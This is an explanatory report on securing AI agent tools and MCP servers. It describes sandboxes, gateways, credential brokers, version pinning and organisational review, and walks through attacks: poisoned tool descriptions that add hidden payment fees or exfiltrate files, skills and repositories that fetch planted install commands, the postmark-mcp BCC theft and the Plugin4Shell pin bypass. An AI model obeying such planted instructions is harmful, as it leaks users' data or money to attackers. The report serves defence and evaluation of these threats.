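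The tool ran under seven configurations of MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's open-source system for confining MCP tools. With its strongest controls on, the system blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host in every trial, but the hidden documents still got out in every trial under all seven configurations.

Aun and colleagues then had a language model write versions of another tool that leaked data, and 91 of them worked. An allowlist stopped the 71 that sent data to the attacker's host but none of the 20 that used a permitted host. The split reflects how the researchers generated the tools, so it doesn't predict which route real attackers would take.

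Their own defence, called germline execution, limits the data that each running copy of a tool holds. Suppose a user gives the tool an invoice and a salary sheet, and the text-recognition service may see only the invoice:

1. The host keeps a clean process with the tool loaded. This process never receives any user data.
2. For each call, the host starts copies from that process. Here one copy gets only the invoice, and another gets both documents.
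3. A broker sends requests to the text-recognition service only from the copy that has the invoice alone.
4. The copy with both documents returns its answer to the agent, and the host discards both copies.

Any hidden code still runs, but the copy that can reach the service has no salary data to leak. Out of 153 attack runs, Aun and colleagues detected leaks in none with this method, 51 with ordinary confinement and 114 with only a signature check.

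Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and a call that needed three took 97. On four official MCP servers, the median time per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110. The labelling is probably a bigger obstacle than the delay, because someone has to decide which services may see each document. Tools that keep data between calls must also store it through the broker, so some would need rewriting. The method isn't designed to stop harmful commands to a permitted service.

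### Keeping credentials away from tools

About 80% of the 296 popular servers that Bühler and colleagues analysed need to read environment variables, the settings where developers often keep keys. A server that can read all of them can take other tools' keys. AgentBound gives each server only the variables the user has approved, but the server can still read its own key.

A broker can keep even that key from the tool. The tool specifies the request it needs, and the broker adds the key and sends the request. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* cites a proposal of this kind called CapSeal. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* recommends the simpler precaution of restricting each key to the services and applications that need it. A thief can then do less with a stolen key.

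None of this prevents misuse while the tool is connected. As Unit 42 warns, a malicious skill can act through the agent's signed-in sessions, so it doesn't need to see a password.

Storing keys centrally also creates a larger target. In October 2026, OpenCode confirmed a breach of a service that let teams share access to AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the breach exposed keys that users had stored there.

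### What a gateway can check

A gateway sits between the host and its MCP servers, and every call and reply passes through it. It can block a tool, check the arguments, remove personal data or secrets, and keep a log.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* compares two such checkpoints: the author's own system (HCP) and a separate gateway built for comparison. Both check who is calling, which resource the call would really touch, and whether the caller has permission for it. A user's "yes" to a prompt doesn't replace missing permission. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate tasks, and HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to copying a file. The same author wrote the systems and the test cases, so the perfect scores are little evidence of how the systems would handle attacks the author didn't think of.

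Leaks through permitted calls are harder to stop. In the study, limiting what a session could send after reading sensitive data stopped leaks only by blocking unrelated work as well. Giving the agent a reference instead of the sensitive text worked better. The agent could pass the reference only to approved tools, which blocked every tested leak of such a reference without blocking unrelated work. However, the agent can't summarise a document if it receives only a reference to it.

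A gateway also misses whatever a local server does outside MCP. If the server's code opens a file directly, no call passes through the gateway, so local servers need a sandbox as well.

### Remote servers

A host can't put a developer's remote server in a container, limit its connections or confirm that it deletes what it receives. The host controls only what it sends and what it does with the replies.

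Models can send tools sensitive data that the tools don't need. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, in *MCP Tools*, describe a code-formatting tool whose description asked for the whole conversation in an argument called `context`. GitHub Copilot filled it with details of the user's files and computer, a list of its own tools and part of its system prompt. They warn that an argument name such as `summary_of_environment_details` can be enough to draw out such data, even without an instruction. A gateway could remove such an argument or search it for secrets before the data reaches a remote server, since nobody can reliably get it back afterwards.

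Tool replies can contain planted instructions, so some hosts keep the raw text away from the main model. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code fetches a web page, a separate model call usually reads the page and Claude receives only that call's answer. Google Cloud recommends filtering both tool calls and replies, and clearly marking retrieved text as data. These measures reduce the risk, but a planted instruction may still get past the filter or into the separate model's answer.

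Stricter handling of replies blocks some legitimate work. Aun and colleagues tested a remote tool that remembered private data from one call and returned it in a later one. When the host judged each reply only by the current call, two secrets reached a public destination. When it assumed the worst about every reply, it stopped both leaks but blocked three public posts involving an honest remote tool, up from one.

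An organisation that can get a server's code can avoid some of this by running the server itself. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* suggests keeping trusted servers on users' machines and running untrusted ones in sandboxes on managed infrastructure. The sandboxes protect users' machines and let the organisation restrict the servers' connections. An organisation can't do this with a commercial service whose developer won't share the code.

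### Why a sandbox doesn't stop a poisoned description

A sandbox doesn't prevent shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. Beretta and colleagues give the example of `daily_quote`, a tool whose description instructs the model to add a hidden 0.5% fee to every payment made with a different tool and send the fee to the attacker's account.

Suppose the host runs both tools in tightly restricted containers. The quote tool makes no outside connections, and the payment tool connects only to its usual payment service. Neither container would block the attack, because it happens in the model's context, outside both containers.

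A sandbox does help if the attack requires the misdirected tool to do something the sandbox blocks. Bühler and colleagues describe a poisoned description that tells the agent to overwrite every source file it reads and send the contents to `malicious.org`. The attack fails if the file tool can only read the source files and the web tool can only reach a documentation site. For payments, the equivalent protection is a limit on the amount or recipient, which a gateway can enforce but a container usually can't.

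### The OpenCode sign-in flaw

Gateways and approval prompts mostly act on tool calls, but a malicious server can attack the host before the agent makes one. On 19 October 2026, the security company Pillar Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in OpenCode, which has over 218,000 stars on GitHub. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) explains how the attack worked on Windows:

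1. A developer who had added a remote MCP server started signing in to it.
2. The server supplied the address of the sign-in page, which is a normal part of OAuth.
3. OpenCode passed the address to a helper package that opens the browser. The package built a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line, without making the address safe to include.
4. PowerShell ran the attacker's command, which was hidden in the address, with the developer's own access.

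The server could have been legitimate when the developer added it and come under an attacker's control later. The attack worked with an ordinary HTTPS address, so checking for HTTPS didn't prevent it. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) and Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* report similar attacks on other hosts, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

A sandbox around MCP servers would have made no difference, because this server was remote and the vulnerable code was in the host. Running OpenCode itself in a virtual machine would have limited what the command could reach. OpenCode's security policy recommends a container or virtual machine to anyone who needs isolation, and warns that the tool's permission prompts don't provide it.

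Pillar reported the flaw privately on 29 August. OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33, but replied that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. Anomaly published no advisory and didn't request a CVE number, the public identifier that vulnerability scanners rely on. Users therefore have to check for themselves whether they have an affected version (1.0.137 to 1.18.32).

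Anomaly's position is reasonable for harm caused by access the user chose to give. If a user runs a local server with full permissions, Anomaly can't guarantee that the server is safe. But someone who signs in to a remote service doesn't expect to give it control of their computer, and Anomaly was responsible for making OpenCode handle the address safely. The lack of an advisory is even harder to defend, since Anomaly had published advisories for other OpenCode flaws that year.

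A similar dispute about MCP's own code is less clear-cut. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the security company OX Security found that software built on the official developer kits would run any command in a local server's settings, even if the server then failed to start. Anthropic called this expected behaviour and said that the user has to approve the change to the settings. Those settings exist to start programs, so Anthropic's position is reasonable when users write them. However, OX Security also ran commands on six companies' live services. A service that accepts these settings from strangers lets them run programs on its machines.

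### Run-time policy layers

Some hosts add a policy layer that decides on each call before it runs. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe one that can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. It goes through its rules in a fixed order and stops at the first decision:

1. Deny anything that is unsafe under all settings.
2. In a read-only session, deny any tool that isn't marked as read-only.
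3. Deny whatever the current task's restrictions forbid.
4. Apply the host's rules, and then those of the current mode.
5. If no rule applies, ask the user if the tool is marked as needing confirmation. Otherwise, allow the call.

This order prevents a broad permission from overriding a restriction on the task. After a denial, Agentao tells the model not to look for a workaround. A misled model might ignore this instruction, but the same rules would still apply to its next call.

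The fifth step is risky for third-party tools, because a call that no rule covers runs without a prompt unless someone has marked the tool. One of the examples in *Agentao* has another weakness. It lets a customer-support agent send a reply if the call includes a confidence score of at least 0.9, but the model supplies that score itself, so an attacker could plant an instruction to write 0.95. It would be safer to compare the recipient with the customer's address on file.

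Jin and colleagues did not measure their system's delay or accuracy. HCP's result suggests that fixed rules add very little delay. Lost functionality is a more likely problem, particularly in scheduled jobs where nobody can answer a prompt. If such a job needs a call that the host didn't foresee, it has to stop.

Rules about the wording of commands are also easy to get around. Anthropic cautions that a Claude Code rule denying `curl`, a program for fetching web pages, matches only the command as written. An agent could fetch the same page with another program. The network limits in Claude Code's sandbox don't depend on how a command is worded.

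Tools can also supply small web pages, such as forms or charts, through an MCP extension called MCP Apps. The host displays each page in a sandboxed frame, which should isolate the page's code from the rest of the application. According to Model Context Protocol, tools declare their page templates in advance so that the host can review them. Actions started in the page go through the same consent and logging as direct tool calls. The frame can't stop a page from displaying false information or asking for a password. Model Context Protocol doesn't report how much the frame slows loading, but hosts can load templates ahead of time, which should reduce the wait.

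### Containment or detection

In March 2026, CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* argued that agent platforms should rely mainly on containing harmful skills and treat detection as a first filter. CertiK, a security company that offers its own skill scanner, argues that attackers can keep rewriting code without changing what it does, and that a skill with an exploitable mistake is as dangerous as a malicious one but harder to recognise. Some dangerous skills will therefore get through. Apple reviews apps before listing them and also confines each app on the phone. CertiK wants the same for skills, with a sandbox by default and permissions that the host enforces for each skill.

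CertiK submitted a web-search skill to ClawHub with a deliberate flaw that let a remote service choose what code the skill loaded. The skill installed without a meaningful warning. When CertiK asked the agent OpenClaw to use it, the remote service ran a command on the host machine that opened the calculator. OpenClaw had a sandbox, but using it was optional.

The experiment is stronger evidence for a default sandbox than it is against detection. OpenClaw's review had marked the skill as suspicious and VirusTotal hadn't finished its scan, but ClawHub let people install it. ClawHub could have prevented this particular failure by holding new skills until both checks were complete and warning users about the suspicious result.

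The main objection to relying on containment is that useful tools need real access. A mail assistant has to read private mail and send messages, and a sandbox that allows both also allows a malicious assistant to send the mail to a stranger. CertiK concedes part of this, saying that people will turn off a sandbox that breaks too many skills or keeps asking for confirmation, which leaves the platform relying on review and warnings again.

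Containment also wouldn't have stopped much of the ClawHavoc campaign, in which skills told users to install malware as a "prerequisite". A sandbox could protect the user's passwords if an agent ran the installation command inside it. But the instructions for Mac users told them to paste the command into a terminal, where the malware would run outside any sandbox, so detecting and removing those skills was the better defence.

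CertiK's argument is strongest for tools that need little access. A file converter can work in one folder with no network, and a weather tool can contact one site and read no files, so a host can confine both tightly regardless of scan results. The argument is weakest for tools that handle private data and communicate with outsiders, because they can do serious harm using only the access they are permitted.

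A marketplace also can't rely on containment, because it doesn't control where people install its skills, and some hosts may have no sandbox. It could ask each developer to declare what access a skill needs, then test whether the skill works within those limits. Reviewers could then spend most of their time on the skills that need private data, outside communication or a separate installation.

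## Controlling changes after approval

Agents may use a tool for months after a reviewer examines it, and the tool can change in that time. In a rug pull, the developer deliberately makes an approved tool harmful. An intruder who takes over the developer's account can do the same, and an honest developer can cause problems with an ordinary update.

Four parts of a tool can change independently. One is the installed package, together with the other packages it needs to run (its dependencies).

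| What changes | Who can change it | What a platform can compare | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The description and the rest of the definition | Whoever runs the server | The old text and the new text | A mail-search tool starts asking for a phone number |
| The code on a remote server | Whoever runs the server | Only the replies | A search tool starts copying queries to another company |
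| The installed package and its dependencies | The package's developer, and the developers of everything it depends on | Every file, if the platform keeps the reviewed copy | A new release copies each email to a stranger |
| Outside content that the tool fetches | Whoever controls the page or record | Nothing in the tool itself | An installation guide gains a new command |

The changes in the second and fourth rows are the hardest to control. In a guide for plugin developers, Red Hat points out that what a remote server returns can change without a commit (a recorded change to the code in a repository), a review or automatic tests.

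### How often connectors change

Tools often change after approval. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 live connectors (37%) changed between mid-May and the end of June 2026. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes, so it benefits if they look alarming, but its main figures are simple counts that anyone who saved the connectors' definitions could check.

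At that rate, a company with 20 connectors should expect about seven of them to change in six weeks (20 × 0.37 = 7.4). The table's last column scales PromptArmor's other counts the same way.

| Change | Number in the study | Expected with 20 connectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tools | 1,686 | 13 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 | 9 |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 | 5 |
| Connectors that began adding general instructions to the model's context | 283 | 2 |
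| New permission scopes | 86 | 0.7 |
| Connectors that moved to a different server address | 50 | 0.4 |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 | 0.2 |
| Tools relabelled from read-only to write | 12 | 0.1 |

The company would therefore need to review around 13 new tools and 9 rewritten descriptions every six weeks. About once every eight months, a read-only connector would gain write access.

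These are averages, and a few connectors account for a lot of the changes. Zscaler's connector for Claude added 122 tools in one day. Many of the connectors that change most belong to services that large companies use, such as Datadog, Slack and GitHub, so a typical company may see more changes than the table suggests. The 37% is also probably too low for a full six weeks. ChatGPT and Claude together listed 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so the 2,517 apparently include many that joined partway through and had less time to change.

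Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32, and its permission scopes went from 1 to 34. Many customers probably wanted the new tools, which included ones to edit and delete messages, but whoever approved the connector in May had approved a much less capable one. Dropbox's connector started with no tools that OpenAI classed as destructive and ended with four. PromptArmor doesn't report that any of the changes were malicious, but it says such changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent.

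The general instructions are a newer concern. ChatGPT added a field that lets a connector put text into the model's context, separately from any tool's description. No connector used it in early May, but 283 did by the end of June. Most use it to help the agent work with their own tools. The connector for the Aleph service also instructs agents to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete, and PromptArmor warns that this feedback could include sensitive data from the user's work.

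### The postmark-mcp package

On 15 September 2025, a developer copied the official MCP server of Postmark, an email delivery company, from GitHub and uploaded the copy to npm as `postmark-mcp`, The Hacker News (2025) reports. In version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, the developer added one line of code to steal email. It made the developer's address a hidden (BCC) recipient of every email the tool sent.

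Koi, which discovered the theft, found that the 15 earlier versions worked properly and that nothing else changed in 1.0.16. The agent would have had no sign of the theft, because the tool still sent the email as asked. Comparing the old and new tool definitions would presumably have shown no difference either. Comparing the code would have shown the added line, and a user who had pinned an earlier version wouldn't have received it.

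Only two days passed between the tool's upload and the harmful version, so the dates don't support Koi's description of the case as an example of a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes harmful. Fifteen releases in two days are a poor reason to trust a developer, but a version number like 1.0.16 may reassure someone who doesn't check the dates.

Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but says this is a guess. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, each by an organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and nobody has published a count of actual victims.

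OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malware, is dated 26 September, nine days after the harmful release. The developer deleted the package from npm when Koi asked about it, but this did not help people who had already installed it. Postmark says it had never published its server on npm, so the package was an impostor from its first version, and an identity check could have prevented the episode.

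### A skill with its instructions on a web page

AIR's test skill, `brand-landingpage`, could become dangerous without an update. It passed review in June 2026 and, by AIR's own count, reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News reports that some of those agents were on corporate accounts, and that AIR also promoted the skill with an Instagram ad. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed every skill scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's.

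Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, read the skill's file and found no malicious line in it. The attack had these parts:

1. The skill's setup phase told the agent to read the documentation for Stitch, Google's design tool, and to treat it as the "ground truth".
2. If the Stitch software was missing, the agent was to install it without bothering the user about the details.
3. A list at the end of the file linked to the documentation. The links went to AIR's lookalike domain.
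4. After the skill had passed its checks, AIR replaced the page behind the link.

The replacement page collected only the user's email address, but an attacker could have put any installation command there. Hoppe points out that an honest developer of a new, fast-changing product might write every one of these instructions. Only the web address was wrong. Pinning the skill would not have helped, because its file stayed the same.

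The same trick works with code. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a software repository that researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme built with ordinary-looking setup instructions. A package in the repository was designed to fail on first use and display an instruction for the agent to run a setup command. That command looked up a DNS text record, which the attacker could edit at any time, and ran whatever it contained. In the test, this gave the attacker remote control of the developer's machine. Reviewers and scanners could not have found the harmful command in the repository because it was never there.

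A reviewer can still find the dependence on outside content, even if the content is harmless at the time of review. A program could list every address that a skill or its scripts fetch from, and the reviewer could check who owns each one. That would have exposed AIR's skill, since Google's tool has its own address. A stricter platform could require developers to put the documentation inside the skill's folder, where any change would go through review. However, the copy would go out of date, perhaps within weeks for a new product.

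Some outside content, such as weather reports and web search results, has to be current, so the host also needs protection when it uses that content. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will run, including anything it downloads, instead of only the command as written. A user who saw "download and run instructions from an unknown server" would be much more likely to refuse.

### OpenAI's daily scan

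OpenAI requires developers to upload a new package to change a plugin's skills or directory listing, and each new package gets its own checks and review. Developers can change the tools on a remote server without uploading anything. OpenAI scans the server every day and makes eligible changes live once they pass automated checks.

Suppose Pinewall, the invented task-list company, makes three changes overnight. It corrects a spelling mistake in the description of `create_task`. It adds a sentence to `search_tasks` telling the agent to run it before any other tool. It also adds a new tool called `delete_list`. If the scan flags the second and third changes, this happens:

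- `create_task` gets its corrected description, because OpenAI judges each tool separately.
- `search_tasks` stays available with its old description. The developer sees the held update next to the live definition, along with the reason for the hold.
- `delete_list` stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it.

Pinewall can fix the problem and immediately request another scan, or appeal to the review team. Automatic updates pause during an appeal. If Pinewall removes a tool from its server, the removal takes effect after the next scan.

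This design keeps a flagged change from reaching the model while someone reviews it, and users still have a working plugin in the meantime. This makes a rug pull through the tool description harder. How much harder depends on the scan, because a harmful description that passes goes live without anyone reading it. OpenAI hasn't published the scan's detection rate.

The scan can't cover code on the developer's server, so a remote version of `postmark-mcp` would pass. It also can't cover web pages or records that a tool fetches after the scan.

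Holding a definition doesn't stop the server's code from changing either. Suppose Pinewall changes `delete_task` to delete tasks permanently instead of moving them to a bin, and the scan holds the new description. Agents will still read that tasks go to the bin, while the server deletes them permanently. OpenAI asks developers to keep their servers compatible with the approved definitions until the new ones are live, but it relies on them to do so.

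A particular customer might also reject a change that passes the scan. OpenAI has no obvious reason to refuse `delete_list` if it is well described and correctly labelled, but a customer who chose Pinewall because it could delete only one task at a time might not want that tool.

Users can do some of this checking themselves. For each tool definition, a program called mcpseal saves a hash, which is a short string computed from the text that changes if the text does. The program sits between the host and its servers and computes the hash again each time a server sends a definition. If the two hashes differ, it blocks the tool and shows the old and new descriptions. Unlike OpenAI's scan, this catches every change to a definition, however well an attacker has disguised it. But it also blocks a tool after harmless edits, such as spelling corrections. With nine rewritten descriptions in six weeks,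 many users would probably start approving them unread.

### Pinning a version

Pinning lets a platform decide when a tool changes, because the host keeps using the exact version that was reviewed until someone chooses another. For a local MCP server, the pin can go in the settings. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* gives the example of writing `some-mcp-server@1.2.3` instead of just the package name. The launcher then won't use version 1.2.4 until someone edits the number, ideally after reading what changed.

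Plugins usually come from repositories managed with Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit, which Git identifies by a 40-character hash of its contents, so altered code would have a different hash. Git also has tags, readable labels such as `v1.2`, but they make weaker pins. Red Hat warns that an attacker who controls a repository can move a tag to a malicious commit unless the repository's settings prevent it.

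Red Hat also wrote in August 2026 that Claude Code's plugin marketplace offers no pinning by content hash. That conflicts with the research on Plugin4Shell, a flaw that defeated this kind of pin in Claude Code. Most likely, pins are optional and Red Hat was describing plugins without one. Anyone who installs an unpinned plugin gets whatever is on the repository's main branch that day.

A remote server's code can't be pinned this way, because the user never has a copy. Even for code on the user's machine, a pin works only if the software checks that it installed what the pin specifies. Two 2026 studies found software without this check.

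### Plugin4Shell

AIR discovered Plugin4Shell in May 2026, told the four affected companies in June and published its findings on 17 September, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026). The flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. In the first three, the attack takes advantage of how Git handles names:

1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and pins it to the hash of the reviewed commit.
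2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch (a named line of development) and gives it that same 40-character string as its name. The branch contains different code.
3. The attacker makes it the repository's default branch.
4. The agent asks Git to check out the string, meaning to put the matching code in the plugin's folder. Git finds both a commit and a branch that fit, and it chooses the branch.
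5. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that the plugin is at the pinned commit.

The agents asked for the right commit but never checked which one they got. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line that compares the two. Written as shell commands, it could look like this:

```sh
git checkout "$PIN"
test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PIN" || exit 1
```

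The second command gets the hash of the commit now in the folder and stops the installation unless that hash matches the pin. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw. It fetched the correct commit but then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's temporary name for whatever it fetched last. An attacker could give a default branch the same name. Comparing the hashes would have detected the mismatch.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because plugins can update in the background without any action by the user, as they do by default in Claude Code and Codex. When the marketplace moves the pin to a newer reviewed version, the agent checks out the code again, and the attacker's branch can replace a plugin that the user installed long ago. The attacker still needs to control the repository and host it on a service that allows branch names that look like commit hashes. Help Net Security reports that GitHub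 refuses such names, while Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow them.

| Agent | Response by late September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June. The release notes don't mention it. |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and the changelog lists the new check. |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix. |
| Gemini CLI | Google won't fix it, because it is retiring the program, and tells users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. |

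GitHub told the researchers that its platform already blocks the deceptive branch names, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. This protects plugins hosted on GitHub, which are probably most of them. But Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, as the researchers pointed out. GitHub's documentation doesn't mention this exception when it describes a pinned installation as immune to branch changes. Since the fix is one comparison, it is hard to see a good reason for leaving it out.

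Google's decision leaves existing Gemini CLI installations exposed for as long as people use them. None of the four companies had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number for vulnerability scanners to look up.

AIR tested working attacks against all four agents, and the accounts of its research don't describe any use by criminals. AIR argues that its SkillJacking findings show how an attacker could get control of enough repositories. It sells a marketplace that it says the flaw didn't affect, but OpenAI's changelog independently confirms that Codex lacked the check.

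A marketplace can reduce the risk by accepting only plugins whose hosts reject such names, or by distributing its own copy of each plugin so that the developer can't add branches to it, but it can't make an agent check what the agent has installed.

### A pinned server with 15 sets of dependencies

Corelight, a network security company, found the second missing check on an administrator's workstation in its own lab. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that one MCP server there was pinned to an exact release but ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody changed its settings. Of the 69 packages it used, 23 changed version, including the encryption library and the MCP developer kit.

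The pin covered only the server's own package. The workstation used `uvx`, which downloads and runs Python packages. The server's developer had supplied a lock file, which lists every dependency with its exact version and hash, but `uvx` did not use it. Each time `uvx` rebuilt the server's environment, it selected the dependencies again from those then available on PyPI, the public Python package registry. As with Plugin4Shell, nothing compared the installed code with a record of the reviewed code.

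A dependency runs with the same access as the server that uses it. In one week, the workstation's MCP servers made over 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall. Anyone who put harmful code into one of those 69 packages could have used the same connections.

A dependency can quickly change what a server does. In a harmless case in August 2025, `uvx` installed a new version of the MCP developer kit under a server for the proof-checking language Lean, and the server stopped working. According to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), the developer fixed it by changing the requirement from "version 1.12.3 or later" to exactly 1.12.3. Users only had to restart the server to get the repair. This convenience helps explain why people like automatic updating, even though it had also caused the fault.

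Corelight's environments changed about once every two days. Harmful releases of hijacked packages are often online for only minutes or hours before someone removes them, so whether a machine installs one depends on when the machine rebuilds. If a harmful release is available for six hours and a machine rebuilds at a random moment once every 48 hours, the chance that it installs the release is one in eight. That is a low risk for one machine in one incident, but with a popular dependency it would mean thousands of infected machines. In one such attack in June 2026, self-spreading malware on PyPI hit packages with MCP-related names and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

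The problem also seems to be common. Corelight examined 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or build. The sample is small, and Corelight doesn't seem to have chosen it at random. James Lagermann, who did the research, says every administrator he has spoken to had at least one such server. After he told the maintainers, one company added the issue to its security reviews and another began repackaging its server.

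Corelight then tried a stricter method on five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started that copy directly instead of through the launcher, and turned off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

A platform can therefore check whether any local server's recommended installation uses a lock file and whether the launcher respects it. A reviewer can do this by installing the server twice, a week apart, and comparing the lists of packages.

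### Frozen versions and missed security fixes

Freezing a tool blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that were important for security. The lock file had kept the older versions the developer chose, along with any known flaws in them.

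Which risk is greater depends on the tool. A flaw in a library matters most when strangers can reach it, for example in a server that accepts connections from the internet or opens documents from unknown senders. Updates to a server that connects to only one internal system can probably wait longer. Malicious updates are a greater threat to tools with valuable credentials, regardless of who can reach the tools.

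If attackers' releases usually disappear within hours, a platform that waits a few days before accepting any ordinary update will avoid most of them. But some last longer. The harmful version of `postmark-mcp`, for example, was public for over a week before the malware database listed it.

Security fixes shouldn't have to wait, so a platform needs some way to recognise them. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains against known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. This works only for announced flaws, so it would have missed the fix for Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, which Anthropic's release notes didn't mention, and the fix for OpenCode's sign-in flaw, for which Anomaly published no advisory. When developers fix flaws without announcing them, pinning versions becomes more dangerous for their users, so a platform that pins versions should also update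 on a regular schedule, perhaps monthly, even if no one has reported a problem.

Each update then needs a review, but only of what changed. Docker does this for its catalogue of MCP servers, which it pins to specific commits. When someone proposes moving a pin, Claude Code and Codex examine the incoming changes and write a report with a label such as `security-risk:high`, and a person makes the decision. A reviewer comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` would have seen one new line containing a stranger's email address.

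Comparing versions is harder for dependencies. If 23 of 69 packages change in five weeks, nobody will read all the differences, and a platform will have to rely mostly on automated checks and the delay. Docker also warns that attackers can plant instructions for the reviewing agents in a comment or file name, which is a good reason to give those agents no credentials and leave the final decision to a person.

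### When a change needs fresh consent

PromptArmor's figures imply that 20 connectors would produce about 27 changes in six weeks, counting new tools, rewritten descriptions and altered inputs. Most of these changes will be improvements, and there are too many to ask users about.

A host should ask only when a change lets the tool do more than the user agreed to. Progent applies this rule to its own policies, and a host could treat changes to tools in the same way:

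| Change | What the host should do |
| --- | --- |
| A tool disappears, or asks for less data | Apply it |
| New wording with the same inputs and effects | Apply it after an automated check |
| A new read-only tool within the existing scopes | Apply it after a check, and tell the user, unless it reaches a new kind of private data |
| A new tool that can write, delete or send | Leave it off until the user agrees |
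| A read-only tool becomes able to write | Block the tool until the user agrees |
| A new input that collects personal data | Keep the old definition until the user agrees |
| A new permission scope | Ask, and say which tool needs it |
| New instructions that affect other tools | Hold them for a reviewer |
| A new owner or server address | Repeat the publisher check, then ask |

This would mean far fewer questions. In PromptArmor's data, a company with 20 connectors would see a new permission scope or a newly writable connector about once every six weeks. New tools that can delete or overwrite would add one or two more events, judging by the 196 that OpenAI flagged in ChatGPT. Other write tools would add to this, but the host can group everything one connector adds into a single question.

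New scopes are the easiest change to control because OAuth normally returns the user to a permission screen before the connected service grants them. New tools are harder. If the user has already given Pinewall a scope that covers all changes to task lists, Pinewall can add `delete_list` without further permission from the task service, so only the host can ask the user to approve the new tool.

The approval request should describe what has changed. "Pinewall has been updated. Continue?" gives the user no basis for a decision. A better request would be "Pinewall can now delete whole lists. Until now it could delete only one task at a time", which takes a few seconds to read. The user should be able to refuse the change and keep the old tools without disconnecting the whole service. Otherwise, people will accept permissions they don't want in order to keep the ones they need.

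Asking users to approve code changes does little to protect them. Almost no user could judge whether a new version of an encryption library is safe, and asking would only shift the blame to them if it wasn't. The host or marketplace has to make that decision. When a tool runs on a remote server, neither of them can see the code change, so in practice they have to assess how much harm the tool could do with the access it already has.

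## Approving tools inside an organisation

A host company can't decide whether a tool suits a particular customer. A connector may belong in a directory and still be unsuitable for a hospital's patient records, so many companies and universities review connectors themselves before staff can use them.

### From request to inventory

A thorough procedure has eight steps:

1. A staff member requests a connector and describes the job it would do.
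2. Someone in the same department becomes its owner and answers for how people use it.
3. A reviewer lists the data it could reach, including data that nobody plans to use.
4. The reviewer checks who publishes it and what they may do with the data.
5. The reviewer goes through its tools one at a time and allows each, requires confirmation for it, or blocks it.
6. A few people try the connector with limited access.
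7. The owner and the reviewer approve it until a fixed date.
8. The reviewer records the decision in an inventory.

According to PromptArmor's *2 in 5 connectors call external AI*, 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service. These calls can send an organisation's data to a company it has never approved, though they aren't necessarily harmful. The reviewer should ask the publisher which other companies process the data.

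To check a tool's publisher, Syracuse University relies mainly on a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time (*Requesting a Claude Connector*). The university holds each request until it receives the report. The report is good evidence of how a company runs its systems, but the audit doesn't test whether a tool's description misleads an agent. A volunteer who maintains a free server is also unlikely to have a report, so an organisation can read the server's code instead. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends that organisations with a code audit process apply their strictest level of review.

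The inventory matters most when someone discloses a flaw and the organisation has to find out quickly whether it is affected. The NSA recommends recording each tool's version, patch history and known security concerns. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre adds what each tool connects to, such as email or file storage. Each entry should also give the tool's owner, its permission scopes and the date its approval ends.

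### Dartmouth's review process

Dartmouth College makes Claude connectors available on request, using the same review process as for Slack, Zoom and Microsoft apps. *ITC Third-Party Application Review* describes this process. The review team usually contacts the requester to discuss the app, then examines its details and scope. It may suggest a similar app already approved. A review can take up to two weeks.

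Dartmouth treats every connector as a new data pipeline that needs its own evaluation. If a connector could reach student records or health data, which US law protects, its security staff must verify that the vendor has suitable data agreements. They also check that nobody keeps the data or uses it for something else.

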